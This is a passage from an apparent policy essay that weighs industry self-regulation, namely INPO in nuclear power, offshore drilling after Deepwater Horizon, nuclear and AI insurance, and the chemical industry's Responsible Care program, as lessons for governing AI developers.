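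Automatic shutdowns fell mostly in the 1980s, while the capability factor rose mostly after 1990. INPO was active throughout, so the timing of these improvements does not show whether INPO caused them either.

INPO's narrower campaigns offer slightly better evidence, because each had a definite target and starting date. For example, main generator failures that cut or delayed power production doubled between 1999 and 2003, and INPO began special visits in 2004. By 2007 it reported that the trend had stabilized and might be improving. However, failures often decline after an unusual peak without any intervention, and the industry had already noticed the problem and had its own reasons to fix it.

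### Davis-Besse

The most serious known failure of the system came to light in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel head of the reactor vessel at one spot, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had developed for years while INPO was evaluating plants about every two years and the NRC was also inspecting them.

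INPO acknowledged in 2007 that similar reactors had had a number of notable leaks since the early 1980s, some of which had corroded important components. It began special visits to examine steam generators in 1996 and boiling-water reactor vessels in 2001, but it did not start comparable visits for the part that failed at Davis-Besse until 2003, the year after the discovery.

INPO blamed the plant's safety culture, its term for values and behaviour that put nuclear safety first. It concluded that problems had developed over time and that recognising them earlier could have prevented or reduced the damage. It recommended that every plant discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, periodically assess its own respect for safety, and investigate any abnormal condition it could not readily explain. By 2007 every American plant had adopted the recommendations, and INPO's teams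 had checked each one. INPO also published safety culture principles in 2004 and added them to its performance objectives in 2005.

The speed of this response is a strength of peer evaluation. INPO could change what its evaluators looked for throughout the industry without waiting for a new law, and by 2007 it believed plants were finding damage before leaks occurred. But the response came only after the failure, and the failure raises a doubt about using peers as inspectors, because people who work at similar plants may accept the same warning signs as normal. Peers are well placed to see that one plant is worse than the rest, as they did at Peach Bottom, but they may overlook a weakness the whole industry shares.

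### The dispute over confidentiality

INPO argues that secrecy keeps plant staff frank. An operator who admits to skipping a check helps the plant improve, but might say nothing if the admission could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO therefore expects members to keep its reports within the company and not to use them in litigation or for competitive advantage.

Confidentiality also makes it easier for evaluators to give a low rating. If ratings were public, a 5 could cause a political crisis for the utility, and evaluators who knew this might hesitate to give one. In private they can be blunt, as Pate was with the Philadelphia Electric Company.

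The objection to keeping INPO's findings confidential is that people who live near a plant bear much of the risk but cannot learn what the evaluators found or judge whether INPO is strict enough. By 2007, INPO had not given any plant a 5, its worst rating, for more than a decade, and outsiders could not tell whether plants had improved that much or evaluators had become more lenient. INPO says that standards had risen substantially over the years.

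Secrecy can also help a company mislead others. In November 1987, after INPO had found serious problems at both Peach Bottom and the head office, the company's senior managers told outside groups that things were going well. The groups could not check this against INPO's findings until the January letter circulated. Pennsylvania's government then cited the letter when it called for formal public hearings, arguing that only hearings would give it access to the company's internal documents.

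INPO's conduct in that case suggests a compromise in which evaluations normally stay private, but a firm loses that protection if it persistently fails to act. The firm might have acted sooner if it had known from the start that continued resistance would lead to disclosure. But somebody must decide when to disclose, and in 1988 that was INPO, which the utilities govern and fund. INPO made its request nine months after the NRC had closed the plant, when the public already knew that something was badly wrong. It had not done so after the first 5, when the reactors were still running.

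Confidentiality makes INPO harder to assess from outside, because researchers can't routinely compare a plant's rating with its later safety record. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether the ratings identify dangerous plants.

### Offshore drilling as a test of transfer

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. By December the commission was considering a self-regulating safety organization modelled on INPO (Insurance Journal, 2010). The commission recommended one in its final report in January 2011.

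The commission argued that regulation alone would not make drilling safe enough and wanted industry self-policing "as a supplement to government oversight", Snow reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It did not think the new body could replace the state. It also recommended giving responsibility for offshore safety to a new independent agency, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

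The commission had some evidence that the offshore oil and gas industry could operate more safely. From 2004 to 2009, the industry's death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the commission's final report, attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation rather than to the nature of the work.

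*The spill report*, an editorial in the trade journal Oil & Gas Journal, argued that the proposal deserved serious attention because continued public doubt about safety would hold up leases and permits. This is the same shared-reputation argument that sustains INPO. But the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, objected that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, Safety+Health reported.

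The offshore oil industry built something more limited than INPO. Two groups, the Marine Well Containment Company and Helix Energy Solutions, prepared equipment to contain another blowout. The commission welcomed this but warned that the systems were designed for a repeat of the Deepwater Horizon spill, not for every possible catastrophe. They were also meant for responding to an accident, whereas INPO's evaluations are meant to prevent one. API developed its own safety program and in 2011 opened the Center for Offshore Safety, which remained part of API.

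That arrangement lacked INPO's separation between safety and lobbying. INPO does no public, media or legislative work to promote nuclear power, because it fears losing its credibility. API was the oil industry's principal lobbyist and also wrote many of its safety standards. Industry officials told the commission that those standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. API had also resisted for years a federal rule that would have required every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system.

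The structure of the offshore drilling industry was another obstacle. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, which is responsible for the plant's safety, and the operator's chief executive can attend the exit meeting. BP was in overall charge of its well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed 9 of the 11 people who died, and Halliburton supplied the cement. All three contributed to the accident, so an evaluation of BP's management alone would have missed much of the danger. There were also far more firms to recruit. Between 1996 and 2009, more than 40 companies in the Gulf lost control of a well at least once, about twice as many companies as INPO has members.

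These firms competed with one another, whereas the nuclear utilities were largely not competitors when they created INPO. Utilities now compete in some places and still share safety information through INPO, so such a program can survive competition once it exists. Competition may make a program harder to start, because each firm would be opening its operations to rivals before it had any reason to trust them.

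The offshore industry also had much weaker government regulation behind it. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, federal regulators had no meaningful rules on how to cement a well or test the cement, and none on the pressure test that checks whether a well is sealed. They had often adopted API's standards as their own regulations, so weak industry standards produced weak federal ones. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the regulator had its own standards, reached its own judgement of the company's management and shut the plant after private pressure failed.

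## Contract evidence: insurance and liability tied to safety performance

The insurance contracts of American nuclear plants show how closely the industry has tied the price and availability of cover to INPO's judgements.

### How American nuclear insurance works

A nuclear plant needs property insurance, which pays to clean up and repair the plant, and liability insurance, which compensates people outside it.

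Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual whose members are the utilities it insures, provides the property insurance. It is now the only company that does so, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The NRC began to require this insurance after Three Mile Island because it feared that a utility might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site. NEIL aims to keep enough money to cover two losses at its full policy limit. It can also demand up to ten times the annual premium from each member, but had never done so as of Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

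A nuclear plant's first layer of liability insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that dates from 1956. In 2025 a plant paid the pool about $1.5 million on average for $500 million of cover. If damages exceed that amount, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now makes the whole industry pay. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 1998 report to Congress by Bailey, Blake and colleagues, says that reactor owners and suppliers had indicated they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability. At first the government promised to pay up to $500 million itself. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after an accident, and by late 1982 these had replaced the government's promise for commercial reactors.

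| Cover | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| Property | NEIL | At least $1.06 billion per site |
| Liability, first layer | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Liability, second layer | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to $158.0 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a 5 per cent surcharge |
| Total liability cover for one accident | | About $16.3 billion |

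If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, the pool would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would split the other $4.5 billion equally, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. It would have about two years to pay, because the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). (The NRC's 2026 national report gives the limit as $7.9 million, which is the amount of the surcharge.) No accident has yet reached the second layer. Three Mile Island, the most expensive so far, cost the insurers about $71 million.

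The second layer gives a utility more reason to worry about other companies' plants than about its own. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same retrospective premium as everyone else. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of the $5 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points saves the industry an expected $4.5 million a year in retrospective premiums, but saves the owner of a single reactor only about $47,000. A utility therefore has a financial reason to want a body like INPO to inspect its peers.

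That reason alone would not justify INPO's cost. If the largest possible call were spread evenly over INPO's 22 members, each would owe about $716 million, compared with average dues of roughly $5 million a year. To save members as much in expected premiums as they pay in dues, INPO would have to lower the yearly chance of such an accident somewhere in the country by 0.7 percentage points, a large reduction for an event that has never happened. The utilities must also value what INPO does for their own plants, their reputation and their relations with the NRC.

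Price-Anderson also caps the industry's liability for an accident. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three reactors released radiation, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at an American site would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest. Critics call the cap a subsidy. It lets utilities leave part of the potential harm out of their decisions about safety.

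### Where INPO appears in the contracts

*Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015), a submission to the NRC, contains the NEIL policy that covered the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, for the year from April 2014. The plant paid $4.785 million for up to $1.5 billion of cover, and NEIL could demand another $47.85 million if members' losses required it.

One clause requires the utility to tell NEIL within seven days if INPO puts the plant in category 5, the worst rating, and to pay any extra premium that results. Compliance is a condition of the cover, so NEIL might refuse to pay for an accident if the utility had hidden a 5. The clause does not set the amount of the extra premium or apply to a plant whose rating falls from 1 to 3. By 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade, so utilities can rarely have paid this charge.

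Another clause ends the policy automatically if INPO suspends a utility's membership and nobody tells NEIL within five business days. A utility that reports its suspension promptly avoids automatic termination, but NEIL's board can still cancel the policy at any time on 60 days' notice.

INPO ratings also affect insurance in ways the policy does not specify. INPO's section of the NRC's national report confirms that evaluation results affect members' insurance rates, but gives no figures for how much a lower rating costs a member. NEIL also examines INPO's evaluation reports for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant.

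Deductibles, the part of a loss the plant pays itself, depend on NEIL's own safety standards. If the South Texas plant broke a mandatory standard, NEIL could raise its premium or deductible, or suspend cover for the equipment involved. If NEIL found a dangerous condition, it could ask the plant to take the equipment out of service and, if the plant refused, suspend the relevant cover at once. It could also suspend cover after an NRC shutdown order. A utility that lost its cover in any of these ways would still have to contribute to other members' losses.

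NEIL offers a discount to plants that accept a higher deductible, and in December 2017 its board revised the terms to encourage more plants to accept one, according to Aon's *U.S. Power Industry Update* (2018). A higher deductible gives a utility more reason to take care, as do the policy's exclusions for corrosion and ordinary wear. Under these terms, the utility at Davis-Besse would probably have had to pay for the corroded reactor head itself.

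The liability pool's prices depend mostly on things a plant's managers cannot change. Bailey and colleagues list six factors the pool considered in 1998, and reactor size and location usually mattered most. The pool could also give a plant a credit or a charge for its operating history, including its record with regulators, but INPO's rating was not on the list. Premiums that year ranged from $190,500 for a single rural reactor to $722,500 for a large urban site.

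Premiums are small compared with a plant's other costs. If NEIL had doubled the South Texas premium, the extra $4.8 million would have equalled about five days' sales from one 1,000-megawatt reactor, at the $40 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier. Losing cover would be far more serious than paying a higher premium.

Suspension from INPO gives NEIL an obvious reason to cancel a plant's insurance, though it does not end the cover by itself. No other company sells the property insurance that the NRC requires, but the NRC's rule allows a utility to show that it has equivalent protection of another kind, so a very rich company might manage without NEIL. The documents therefore support a weaker version of the claim, often made by commentators, that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. For most utilities the threat of losing cover is credible, but it depends on a decision by NEIL's board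 and on a federal rule. INPO, a voluntary body, has this power over its members partly because the government made insurance compulsory.

### Ignoring a standard in court

Ignoring a published safety standard can cost a company money even if no insurer enforces it. If someone is hurt, the victim's lawyer can present the standard in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs that received the weather forecast had taken shelter. The court held that the two tugs were unseaworthy without radios. The tugs' owners argued that most of the industry didn't supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand replied that an entire industry "may have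 unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide in the end what care is required.

The decision therefore does more to stop companies from using a lax standard as a defense than to punish those that ignore a strict one. But American courts do treat departing from custom as evidence of negligence, and following it as evidence of care, though neither is conclusive. A recommendation that few companies follow is weaker evidence than an established custom, although a company that helped write it could hardly claim it didn't know of the danger.

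Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident involving an AI model does $400 million of harm. The developer has a 30 per cent chance of losing in court if it ran a recommended test, and a 70 per cent chance if it didn't. Skipping the test therefore raises its expected damages from $120 million to $280 million if the accident happens. If the chance of such an accident is 1 per cent a year, skipping the test adds $1.6 million a year to the developer's expected damages. Avoiding that expense would not justify a $10 million test, like the one in the earlier example, but it could persuade a company that already had other reasons to comply.

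Companies have some reason to follow such a recommendation even if they have promised their rivals nothing, because each faces the risk of a lawsuit alone. The recommendation is therefore well suited to companies that adopt it independently. The same risk gives companies a reason to keep their recommendations vague, since a precise one is easier to use against them.

This kind of evidence matters much less after a severe nuclear accident. Reactor owners must then waive most of their legal defences, and victims need to prove only that the release caused their injuries, not that anyone was careless.

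### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often control risk better than government regulators. An insurer pays for accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them, and it sees the claims of many firms, so it can learn which precautions work. It can inspect its customers, charge the riskier ones more and refuse to insure the worst.

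Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to do much to make their customers safer. For example, an insurer that pays for research into safer methods may be unable to stop its competitors from using the results. A customer can also switch insurers the year after its insurer has helped it become safer.

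Steam boilers are the best-known example in favour of insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance with regular inspections by its own engineers, and spent much of its premium income on the inspections. Boilers suited this approach because they exploded often enough for engineers to learn why, an inspector could find a corroded plate before it burst, and one explosion did not set off others across the country. But insurers were only partly responsible for the steady fall in explosions. Engineers published a national boiler code in 1915, and states passed inspection laws, many of which accepted an insurer's inspection in place of the state's. Factories that bought insurance may also have been more careful to begin with.

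Cyber insurance has a poorer record. In the 2010s many insurers competed for this growing business by using short questionnaires and doing few real inspections. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had so far done little to improve security. Insurers raised prices sharply and began to require precautions such as a second login step only after heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The new terms probably pushed some firms to improve their security, but from 2023 competition brought prices down again.

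NEIL avoids several of the problems that Abraham and Schwarcz describe. It employs engineers to help its members prevent losses, and no rival insurer can benefit from their work. INPO gives NEIL detailed reports on each plant. Members pay for one another's losses, so they have a reason to accept strict terms for everyone. They also help settle disputes, since a utility that contests a decision can ask for a non-binding written opinion from a panel of five employees of other member companies.

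These features make it plausible that NEIL improves safety, but its effect is as hard to isolate as INPO's, because NEIL insures almost every American nuclear plant.

### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Most companies that use AI have relied on ordinary business insurance, which often doesn't mention AI. Insurers began preparing explicit exclusions in 2025. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for AI-related claims in several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plan to do so.

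Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI, often after testing the system. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched the same year, wrote a safety and security standard for AI agents. Outside auditors check companies against the standard, and the results help determine the terms and price of their insurance. This is closer to the nuclear arrangement, in which an INPO evaluation can affect what a company pays NEIL.

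These products mainly cover everyday failures, such as a customer-service agent that gives wrong answers or leaks data. Their customers are more often companies that deploy AI than the few that develop the most capable models. The developers' own cover is small. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than a fiftieth of the liability cover available for a single American reactor accident.

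### Pricing a catastrophe without claims data

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are none yet from an AI catastrophe. Nuclear insurers still had too few claims to calculate from after forty years, so they relied on judgement. According to Bailey and colleagues, the liability pool set a price for a plant's first $1 million of cover and charged a falling percentage of it for each further million, down to 2 per cent. If the first million cost $40,000, the last cost $800 and the full $200 million available at the time cost about $398,000, close to the real average of $410,000 in 1998. Charging $800 for the last million breaks even only if a loss large enough to reach it happens no more than once in 1,250 years at each plant, which nobody had the records to confirm.

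The pool limited the damage from a bad guess in two ways. It started with only $60 million of cover in 1957 and raised the amount slowly. It also put about three-quarters of the premiums in a reserve for ten years and then returned whatever claims had not used up. By 1997 it had given back about 62 per cent of the reserve premiums paid in the first three decades. AI insurers could copy both methods, so the lack of claims data does not rule out modest cover. But the nuclear pool could start small because the government had promised to pay for much of a larger disaster.

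AI losses may also be harder to spread. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will seldom see as many as twenty. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a single flaw would hit them all at once, the average yearly loss is still $10 million, but it comes as one $10 billion loss about once in a thousand years. Premiums could seem adequate for decades and then fail to cover that loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

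### A commercial insurer compared with a mutual

An AI company that dislikes one insurer's conditions can try another, or release its models without the insurance that a nuclear operator must have to run a reactor. Insurers therefore have the most influence over smaller AI firms whose customers demand proof of insurance, and the least over the large developers whose failures could do the most harm.

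Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear precedent to propose a law that would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and require them to insure against that liability. Insurers would then have a reason to monitor the developers and press them to take precautions. How well this worked would depend on whether insurers could see how the developers operate internally, as NEIL can through INPO.

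AI companies could instead form a mutual, which would give each of them a direct financial interest in the others' safety. But with so few members, each could owe a large sum. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had to raise the $15.8 billion that 95 reactors would provide, each would owe about $2.6 billion. NEIL guards against members that can't pay by requiring an investment-grade credit rating or collateral, and a young AI company might struggle to offer either. A shared flaw could also cause losses at several members at once, when each was relying on the others for money.

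Competition would make the arrangement harder still. To price one another's risks, the companies would have to let inspectors see unreleased models and security weaknesses, and agree on the precautions members must take. Federal law partly exempts the business of insurance from antitrust rules, but a court might not extend that exemption to an agreement between AI companies about how to test or release their products.

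## Statistical evidence: membership conditions in the chemical industry

In the chemical industry, unlike in nuclear power, firms inside a safety program can be compared with similar firms outside it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that in 1990, 130 of roughly 1,500 American chemical firms belonged to the trade association now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), which runs the Responsible Care safety program. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

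### What members must do

A company that joins the American Chemistry Council (ACC) must apply Responsible Care to its American operations. Its chief executive or another senior executive signs the guiding principles, according to the ACC's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019). The company must follow three codes (process safety, product safety and security), report performance figures to the ACC every year, and pass an outside audit. Nearly 100 partner businesses in transport, storage and logistics have accepted the same duties, according to the ACC's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*.

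The auditors come from independent firms that the American Chemistry Council (ACC) has approved and a national accreditation board monitors. The ACC's *Illustrating Progress & Performance* describes how they read the company's records, watch people at work and interview employees. Companies must renew their certificates every three years, according to the ACC's *Management System Certification*. The auditors visit the headquarters and a sample of other sites. *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*, by the ACC member Kuraray, puts the required sample at 30 per cent of American sites, including the headquarters. A company with 20 sites would then need audits at only six of them in each three-year cycle. According to *RC14001 & RCMS*, a guide by the certification firm DNV, companies can choose between two standards, one of which requires no checks between certifications.

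These audits test how a company manages safety and pollution, and a company can pass with poor results. The company must have a system for identifying hazards, setting goals with deadlines, training staff and investigating accidents. But it chooses its own goals and what to measure, so two companies with very different emissions can both pass.

### From self-evaluation to outside audits

The American program did not require any outside check for more than a decade. Six codes listed over 100 management practices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The codes set no level of performance. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste and releases but let each company decide how large they would be. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. During the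 1990s the association added a voluntary peer review, and more than 60 per cent of members took part.

In 2002 the ACC's board decided to require outside certification, which became mandatory from 2005. Debra Phillips, who managed the program, wrote in a 2006 article that performance had levelled off in some areas, and that outsiders gave the program little recognition and wanted independent oversight. The share of the program that went beyond what regulations required had also fallen, from 87 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent in 2002. A member that ignored most of the program's demands in 2002 would therefore have risked a government penalty as well as the association's disapproval.

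Members argued hard over the change. The industry was in a downturn, audits were expensive, and some feared that Responsible Care would become mere paperwork. Others objected that no one had shown that management systems improved performance. By 2006 auditors had certified more than 50 headquarters and about 100 other facilities.

### What happens to members who fail

The association's stated policy in the 1990s was to revoke the membership of any company whose operations were persistently inconsistent with Responsible Care, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone. It had begun to contact members whose progress looked slow and offer them help, which one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute this restraint partly to antitrust law.

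Companies that fail to meet their audit obligations now face the ACC's "Governance process". The ACC's public guide to the audits specifies no penalty, and its main public descriptions of the program mention no expulsions. Twenty-one state legislators urged the ACC to expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products for unethical behaviour, according to SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*. The three were the world's main producers of brominated flame retardants, so expelling them would have left most of that business outside the program.

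*Responsible Care*, a case study of the original program (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), reports that Canadian officials acknowledged the same dilemma. If an association keeps a company that breaks the law, the public may stop believing in the program. If it expels the company, it loses its influence over a firm whose accidents will still damage the whole industry's reputation.

### Community verification in Canada

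The Canadian association began verifying its members' compliance in 1994, about a decade before American certification became compulsory. Each verification team included industry experts, a representative of the program's national advisory panel, and someone from the community where the company operated. The panel consisted of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates. New members had three years to put 152 code elements into practice.

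A resident is unlikely to spot a badly designed valve, so the team needed experts too. But the resident lives with the risk and has no commercial reason to overlook a problem.

Chief executives also met every quarter in regional groups, where each had to report progress to the others. Moffet and colleagues attribute much of the program's effect to this peer pressure and to the technical help that large companies gave small ones. Some members said certification had helped them get permits, loans or insurance, and at least one said its banks had lowered its interest rate.

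By 1998 the Canadian association had asked one company to leave because it had not done the required public outreach. Another had left after a disagreement about advertising. But certification did not guarantee that a company obeyed the law. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation.

Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. New reporting rules, legal limits on some chemicals and a government-sponsored voluntary program all contributed to the reduction. The members accounted for more than 90 per cent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there were few non-members to compare them with. Researchers have therefore had to look at the United States to find out what membership itself achieves.

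### How King and Lenox measured pollution

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, a period that began before the program and included its first seven years.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted the pollution from each of 246 chemicals using the federal threshold for reporting an accidental spill. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

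They also had to allow for size and product, since a large pesticide factory normally emits more than a small bottler of industrial gas. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated the expected emissions of a plant with a given number of employees. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual and expected emissions, expressed on a common scale. They then averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

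Suppose, for example, that a plant emits 130 units when similar plants emit 100. The next year it emits 120, but similar plants emit 85. The plant is cleaner than it was, but its relative performance, which this score measures, has worsened because the gap has grown from 30 to 35 units.

### Members improved more slowly

In 1990, the firms that joined were already larger and better known than other chemical firms, focused more on chemicals, and operated in dirtier branches of the industry. They were also dirtier than other firms of their size in the same branch. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although members might also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

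After controlling for size, visibility, branch of the industry and starting level of pollution, King and Lenox found that members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members' from 1990 to 1996. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where one point is roughly the typical spread among similar plants. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms that join and firms that don't. Members still appeared to do slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during those years, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

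The comparison of the years before and after 1990 is more persuasive. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rate rose by about 2. At the plant level, the rate rose by 6 to 11 points for members and 13 to 19 for non-members. The difference was statistically significant in all four versions of the calculation, including those that compared each firm or plant with itself.

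Even this does not prove that the program slowed its members' improvement. Members might have made their cheapest reductions sooner than other firms. King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it, in which case the program reduced pollution at those firms' plants. Their calculations explained no more than 7 per cent of the overall variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so slower improvement does not mean that members were getting dirtier.

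### Why King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions

Before looking at the figures, King and Lenox proposed three ways Responsible Care might have worked without penalties: executives could shame laggards in private meetings, managers could absorb new values from the codes, and companies could learn from one another how to cut pollution more cheaply. Each should have made members improve faster than outsiders, but members did not improve faster.

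King and Lenox conclude that free riding overwhelmed these influences. Nobody checked companies' reports on themselves, and the association had never expelled any member. Membership might even have protected polluters, because it made careful and careless firms harder to tell apart. There is some evidence that the new values had not spread far. In a 1995 survey by the American association, seven years into the program, 35 per cent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

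They contrast this with INPO, which had fewer members, less competition among them and a regulator that could act on what it learned. They propose that "informed outsiders" should judge members and apply the penalties. The outsiders could be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaign groups with access to good data.

The argument is plausible, but the data do not test it directly, because no group of chemical firms was subject to the same codes with sanctions for violations. Weak codes could explain the result equally well. If a company could satisfy the pollution code without reducing its toxic emissions, expelling violators would not have reduced emissions much either.

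### Separating the program from the firms that join it

The program could look worse or better than it is, depending on which firms join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this selection effect with instrumental variables. The method relies on something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects a given plant's pollution only through membership. In their hypothetical example, local pressure forces the chemical company Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then takes Dow less additional work, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If plants that enter the program this way become cleaner or dirtier than similar plants outside it, the program is more likely to be the cause.

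For firms with several plants, they therefore used conditions at the firm's other plants, such as the neighbourhood and the share of pollution covered by strict federal rules. For all firms, they also used whether the firm belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, whether it was a member the previous year, and how many other plants in its branch took part.

An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted roughly a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than non-members' plants. Correcting for selection shrank the gap to about 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range was from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Most of the apparent harm from membership was therefore due to which firms had joined.

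The final version, published in 2013, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, and its result was worse for the program. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average relative to comparable plants, and their pollution per unit of activity by 15.1 per cent. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase from membership offset between three and four years of the usual decline.

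The estimate deserves some caution because it changed so much between versions. The method also depends on assumptions that no statistical test can fully confirm. For example, lessons from the New Jersey plant might help Dow clean up in Louisiana whether or not it was a member. A firm's membership in the previous year is a more doubtful instrument, since whatever led the firm to join then may still affect its pollution now. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and even the most favourable end of the earlier range allowed for only a small benefit. The evidence that members did no better is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that the program made them worse.

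Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not establish why membership would increase pollution. Regulators might pay less attention to members, as they apparently did under the federal 33/50 program. Managers might also treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Under the early version of the industry program, the dirtiest plants did relatively better, perhaps because they learned from other members, but the program clearly reduced pollution at only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

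### Accidents

Responsible Care was a response to Bhopal, so pollution may be the wrong test of it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined plant accidents over the same years, 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

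This study required a different instrument, so it used the pressure that pollution regulators put on a firm. Such pressure makes a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but should not directly change the risk of an explosion at a particular plant. That assumption is reasonable, but it may not hold, because a company that rebuilds a plant to reduce its emissions may also make it safer.

The accident study found that membership made serious accidents less likely, while the pollution studies found that members made no better progress on routine emissions than comparable firms, and possibly worse. Both findings can be true because a plant can leak small amounts of solvent every day and never have a fire, and different codes and different staff often deal with the two problems.

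Incentives may also explain the difference. A serious accident damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and brings publicity that hurts the whole industry, so both L and S in the earlier inequality are large. Daily emissions do much less damage to the company, and most of their harm falls on people outside the industry. Companies may have used what they learned about preventing accidents because they already wanted to prevent them.

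The fall in accidents also complicates King and Lenox's explanation, because for most or all of this period the association had no outside audits and had expelled nobody. Sanctions may matter most when following a rule is not in a company's own interest.

### Whether outside audits made a difference

All the studies described so far use data from 2001 or earlier, when members of the program graded themselves. The studies therefore cannot show whether the current program works.

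Two later studies compare members with non-members before and after certification became mandatory in 2005. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses non-members to estimate what would have happened to members without the audits. For instance, if emissions fell by 12 per cent among members and 11 per cent among non-members, the audits could account for at most one percentage point of the fall, and that might be due to chance.

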